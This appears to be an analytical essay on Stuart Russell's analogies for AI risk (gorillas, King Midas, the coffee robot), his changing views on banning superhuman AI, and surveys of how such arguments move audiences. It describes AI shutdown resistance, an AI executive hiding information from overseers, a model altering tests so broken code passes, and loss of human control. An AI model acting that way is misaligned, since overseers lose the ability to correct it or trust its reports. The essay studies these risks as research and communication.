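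Russell wins this exchange, because a species can clearly dominate another without being better at everything. But he doesn't say in his reply which abilities matter, or what happens if a machine is brilliant in some ways and weak in others. For example, he described in his 2023 testimony how his own research group found that Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player can lose to an average player who uses an unusual but legal style. Gorillas have found no such weakness in humans, but people may find more of them in machines, although developers will also be trying to remove them.

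### From a ban to limits on superhuman AI

Russell concedes on pages 135 and 136, as he had in his TED talk, that the gorilla worry alone supports only a ban. In the book, he means a ban on general-purpose, human-level AI. In 2019 he didn't expect such a ban. He estimated that this kind of AI would be worth thousands of trillions of dollars. He also thought a ban would be hard to enforce, because progress comes from people doing mathematics on whiteboards around the world, and nobody knows in advance which equations to forbid.

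Russell did know of a successful ban. More than fifty countries prohibit changes to the human genome that children would inherit, and scientists have almost entirely complied. But that research involves an identifiable procedure, specialised equipment and a branch of medicine that governments already supervised closely. He wrote that nobody had suggested a plausible form for a similar restriction on AI research.

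Russell turns from gorillas to Midas because researchers can work on the problem of wrong objectives without giving up AI. He claims on page 155 that solving the Midas problem would also solve the gorilla problem, because the machines would never come into conflict with people.

By 2023 he had a more practical idea for restricting AI. He told the Senate that only a few manufacturers can make the most advanced chips, in factories costing tens of billions of dollars, and that computers could refuse to run software that lacks a proof of safety. Chip factories are much easier to police than equations on whiteboards. He also admitted in a footnote that his own remedy, machines that learn what people want, was far from ready to serve as a legal standard.

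In October 2025 Russell joined about 800 people in signing a letter that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) reports his reasoning. If people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, he says, an acceptable chance of extinction is between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. This calculation assumes a risk of about 10% over a century, or 0.1% a year. The chief executive of Google has estimated the chance of catastrophe at 10%, but nobody has measured such a risk, so Russell's multiple depends on a guess.

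The ban he wants is conditional. In Handelsblatt's January interview, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he said that human-level AI should not come until there is a clear way to make it safe that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts. Companies would have to prove that their AI is safe, though he admitted that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft. A month later, he called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let companies play Russian roulette with everyone on Earth (Fortune, 2026). In the October interview, he criticised a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development and asked instead for mandatory state certification before release.

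Russell's position has changed considerably since 2019. He still doesn't want to end AI research, but he now asks governments for the kind of restriction he once thought they would never impose. The most likely explanation is that machines have kept improving while no one has found the solution to the Midas problem that was supposed to make a ban unnecessary.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had not signed the October 2025 letter, but on 30 November 2026 he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), companies would need safeguards in place before each step up. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

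Their reasoning conflicts with Russell's claim that solving the Midas problem is enough. They write that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They have a point, since gorillas in a well-run reserve may have everything they need while their keepers still make all the decisions. Russell could reply that people value their autonomy, so a machine that served their preferences would protect it. But people would then keep their autonomy only as long as the machine continued to judge their preferences correctly.

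Limiting intelligence also requires a way to measure it, which makes Kelly's objection a practical problem. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a week before the proposal that limits be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model could stay within such a limit and still become much better at planning or at breaking into computers if its developers trained those abilities in other ways. Companies could then comply with the agreed limit while their models became more dangerous.

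## What is known about the effect on lay audiences

An analogy can reach people, stick in their memory, help them understand an argument, and change their minds, but success at one doesn't guarantee the others. Someone can repeat "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" without being able to explain why the robot disables its off switch, or can fully understand the reasoning and still think it is wrong.

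No known study has shown members of the public any of the three analogies in Russell's own words and then measured what they understood or believed. The evidence comes from studies of similar arguments and more general warnings about AI.

### Reach and repetition

Russell has given long podcast interviews, including one with the British host Steven Bartlett that covers the gorilla and King Midas analogies. Journalists retell the analogies too. Danny Fortson, who interviewed Russell for *The Times* of London in 2019, used the gorilla problem to sum up the danger and King Midas to explain what is wrong with the standard model, but left out the coffee robot. On 5 December 2026, Live Science ran the excerpt from Walsh's *God AI* under a headline about AI's "King Midas" problem.

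References to Midas are a poor measure of Russell's own influence, because the myth is thousands of years old and any writer might choose it independently. References to the coffee line are a better measure, since two people are unlikely to have invented it separately.

A large audience shows neither understanding nor agreement. Download figures don't reveal whether listeners finished the episode, followed the argument or already believed it.

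No study has measured how many people remember the analogies, but individual readers show that remembering them and understanding them do not always go together. *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?* is a review of Russell's book, posted on a forum for the effective altruism movement by a reader who spent three days on the book. It accurately explains that machines may achieve exactly the goals people set and that people can never specify those goals fully, but it mentions none of the three analogies. Fortson repeated the gorilla analogy but got the biology wrong, calling apes "our genetic progenitors" when gorillas and humans only share an ancestor.

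### Understanding

Research on metaphor gives reason to expect an analogy to help. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people use for AI, cites decades of psychological research in which metaphors for crime, illness and intelligence changed people's behaviour without their noticing. This is evidence that metaphors influence people, but not that they improve understanding, since a metaphor can also make a mistaken idea feel clear.

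*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) has more direct evidence about stories. The researchers compared people who read a story about healthcare AI, people who also discussed it, and a control group, then sorted the harms participants named into 17 types. In the control group, three types made up 79% of the answers. Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers are more varied, was 2.3 in the control group, 2.9 with the story and 3.7 with the story and discussion. These values are equivalent to answers spread evenly over about 5, 8 and 13 types.

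Stories helped people think of more ways that AI could go wrong, especially when they could discuss them. But Russell needs his audience to follow one chain of reasoning to its end, which is a different task. A listener might come away from the coffee robot example with several new worries about robots and still not understand why this robot disables its off switch.

### Changing minds

The closest test of the gorilla problem's effect is *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. About 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll, each read one of eleven short arguments. Before and after reading it, they estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment.

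One of the eleven was the "second species argument", which AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out in full. The argument is that humans dominate other animals mainly because they think and coordinate better, and that AI will dominate humans because it will in effect be a species with superior abilities. The list names Russell among those who have discussed this argument favourably, but the wording isn't his. It doesn't mention gorillas, and it ends with an unqualified prediction, whereas Russell asks a question.

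In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average estimate rose about 1.3 points, from 24%. The second species argument raised estimates less than arguments about dangerous tools, the speed of change and people misusing their power. But if AI Impacts divided the 500 people evenly, each argument had only about 45 readers. At the average rates, about nine of them would have raised their estimate and seven lowered it, so the ranking rests on differences too small to mean much.

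AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, which was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It did poorly at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. These answers make it hard to treat a "compelling" rating as a sign that someone has followed an argument.

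The first round also listed counterarguments. One reply to the second species argument was that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but haven't clearly dominated them. Among people shown these counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. Any effect the gorilla analogy has may disappear once readers see a good counterargument.

A longer event shifted people's views further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Kestin and took questions for most of an hour. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12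 percentage points among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

The pattern makes sense because newcomers have more to learn, but the survey had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and one of the researchers was the speaker. Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares interpret this as greater clarity, but people can become more confident without understanding more.

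For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles warning of catastrophic risks. Afterwards, readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The result for loss of control was inconclusive. Those questions included whether people might become unable to turn off advanced AI systems, which is the worry behind the coffee robot. Written warnings can evidently change readers' general opinion of AI, but they may not persuade readers of this particular risk.

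*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. This contradicts some critics' fear that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. The experiment tested only individuals, so funders and regulators could still be distracted.

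Concern doesn't necessarily lead to action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 1,063 Americans saw sets of four messages and chose which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Of the six themes, existential risk came last, while jobs and children did best. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI. The method only ranks messages against each other, so it can't show that the existential messages had no effect, but it does suggest that people are hard to mobilise around Russell's subject, however he presents it.

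### Tests on AI researchers

Interviews with AI researchers, who aren't a lay audience, come closest to testing the coffee argument. Vael Gates interviewed 97 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in early 2022, and *Quantitative analysis of interviews* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports the results. Gates asked them about the claim that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, and that this is dangerous. The example was an AI chief executive that notices its plans fail when people shut it down, so it leaves some information out of the one-page memo it gives them.

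Of the 91 researchers who gave a view, 55 called the shutdown argument valid at some point in the conversation. Of 95 researchers, 55 were also persuaded by a claim close to the King Midas problem, that such systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended. The most common objections to the shutdown argument were that nobody would design the objective that way and that people or other AI systems would keep watch, which is much the same answer LeCun gave Russell.

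Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers five or six months later, and 82 replied. About half said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work because of it. This is the only evidence here about lasting effects, but it relies on what people told their own interviewer, and Gates had no comparison group. In Gates's *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* (2023), accepting the arguments didn't predict who would report a lasting effect, which suggests that even among experts, agreeing with an argument is different from being changed by it.

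Many AI experts have had little exposure to such arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophic risk. The result doesn't show that hearing the arguments makes people worry, because experts who are already worried may be the ones who read about them.

According to The Right Questions' *The Builders Are Racing Blind* (2026), only 21% of the 111 experts in a 2025 survey had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different objectives lead to the same instrumental goals, but 78% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 57% therefore held this view without knowing the term, although some of them may have known the coffee robot analogy.

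### Criticism of the analogies as communication

Russell's stories have characters with plans and opinions, such as gorillas who hold a meeting and a robot that tasers other customers. These stories might lead audiences to conclude that dangerous machines must have human feelings. Hou and colleagues tested a mild version of this concern in their main experiment, giving 718 people neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems in two versions. Where one version described "how they think", for example, the other mentioned only the mechanisms behind the models. On 12 of 13 measures, the combined evidence favoured no difference between the versions.

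This is somewhat reassuring about everyday words like "think", at least after a single reading. But a robot with a taser is much more humanlike than anything in those articles, and the researchers measured opinions about AI, not whether people understood why a machine acts as it does.

This misunderstanding occurs in Fortson's interview with Russell. Fortson asked why a vastly superior AI would keep working for people, and reminded Russell that "we're the gorillas in this scenario". Russell replied that it was wrong to assume machines would treat people as people have treated other species, and that nobody has any idea how to build a conscious machine. His answer fits his theory that the danger comes from the machine's objective, but the gorilla analogy encourages the assumption he was rejecting.

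Russell told Fortson that he only gives interviews to outlets that agree not to illustrate them with a Terminator. Fortson found this a little ironic, because Russell was behind *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film in which tiny armed drones hunt down student protesters. The rule doesn't prevent all such images, since a review of *Human Compatible* had just appeared with a Terminator beside it. Trippenbach and colleagues think these images do damage, because films help people imagine losing control of AI but leave them feeling that the whole subject belongs with superhero villains.

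The Midas story has a different weakness. It can make the problem look like careless wording, as it does in Walsh's excerpt. One version of the Live Science headline also called the AI "ruthless", which implies a bad character that Russell's argument doesn't require. Editors usually write headlines, so the word may be little evidence of Walsh's own view, but many readers see only the headline.

Analogies can also take the place of evidence. Midas is a myth and the coffee robot is a thought experiment, so neither can show how likely a disaster is. The high rating for the dummy argument about music suggests that audiences may not notice when an argument lacks support. Real examples help only if they are well supported. In a passage that Fortson quotes, Russell blames social media algorithms for helping to fuel "the resurgence of fascism" and possibly the end of the European Union and NATO.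 This claim goes far beyond the theory and simulations he later cited to the Senate.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

A good experiment would test one argument at a time and randomly assign people to read one of four texts of similar length: Russell's analogy, a plain statement of the argument, a real incident, or an unrelated passage about AI. The unrelated passage is needed because people may change their answers just because they are asked twice. The coffee argument is the best to start with because Russell gives it a single clear mechanism.

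| Analogy | Plain statement | Real incident | Misreading to test for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee robot | Almost any fixed objective gives a capable machine a reason to avoid shutdown | A language model resisting shutdown in a test | The robot is afraid to die, or someone programmed it to resist |
| King Midas | A machine can achieve its objective and ruin whatever the objective left out | A model altering tests so that a broken program passes | A better-worded wish would have been safe |
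| Gorillas | People may lose control to machines that are much more intelligent | None: no machine has taken control from humanity | The machines would have to despise people |

Researchers should test comprehension with a new case as well as the one in the text. They could describe a machine that waters a greenhouse, then ask whether it has a reason to interfere with its off switch and what would change the answer. Someone who understands the coffee argument will ask whether the machine can plan and whether it knows about the switch. Asking people if they understood, as AI Impacts did, can't replace such a test.

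The researchers should also ask how likely people think a catastrophe is and whether they would support a law requiring an off-switch. The answer format should stay the same throughout, because AI Impacts got different results from sliders, buttons and text boxes. Half of each group should also read a strong counterargument. Four weeks later, participants should retell what they read from memory before answering the questions again.

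Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose the true effect on people's estimates is the 1.3 points that AI Impacts found, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 10 points. Researchers would then need about 930 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With four groups, and a third of the participants dropping out before the follow-up, they would have to recruit about 5,600. A study of comprehension could be smaller, since about 390 people per group would be enough to detect a rise in correct answers from 50% to 60%.

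If the coffee group explained the robot's motive better than the plain-statement group a month later, Russell would have good reason to keep telling audiences to repeat the line. If the coffee group remembered the taser but thought the robot feared death, he would do better to describe a real shutdown test.
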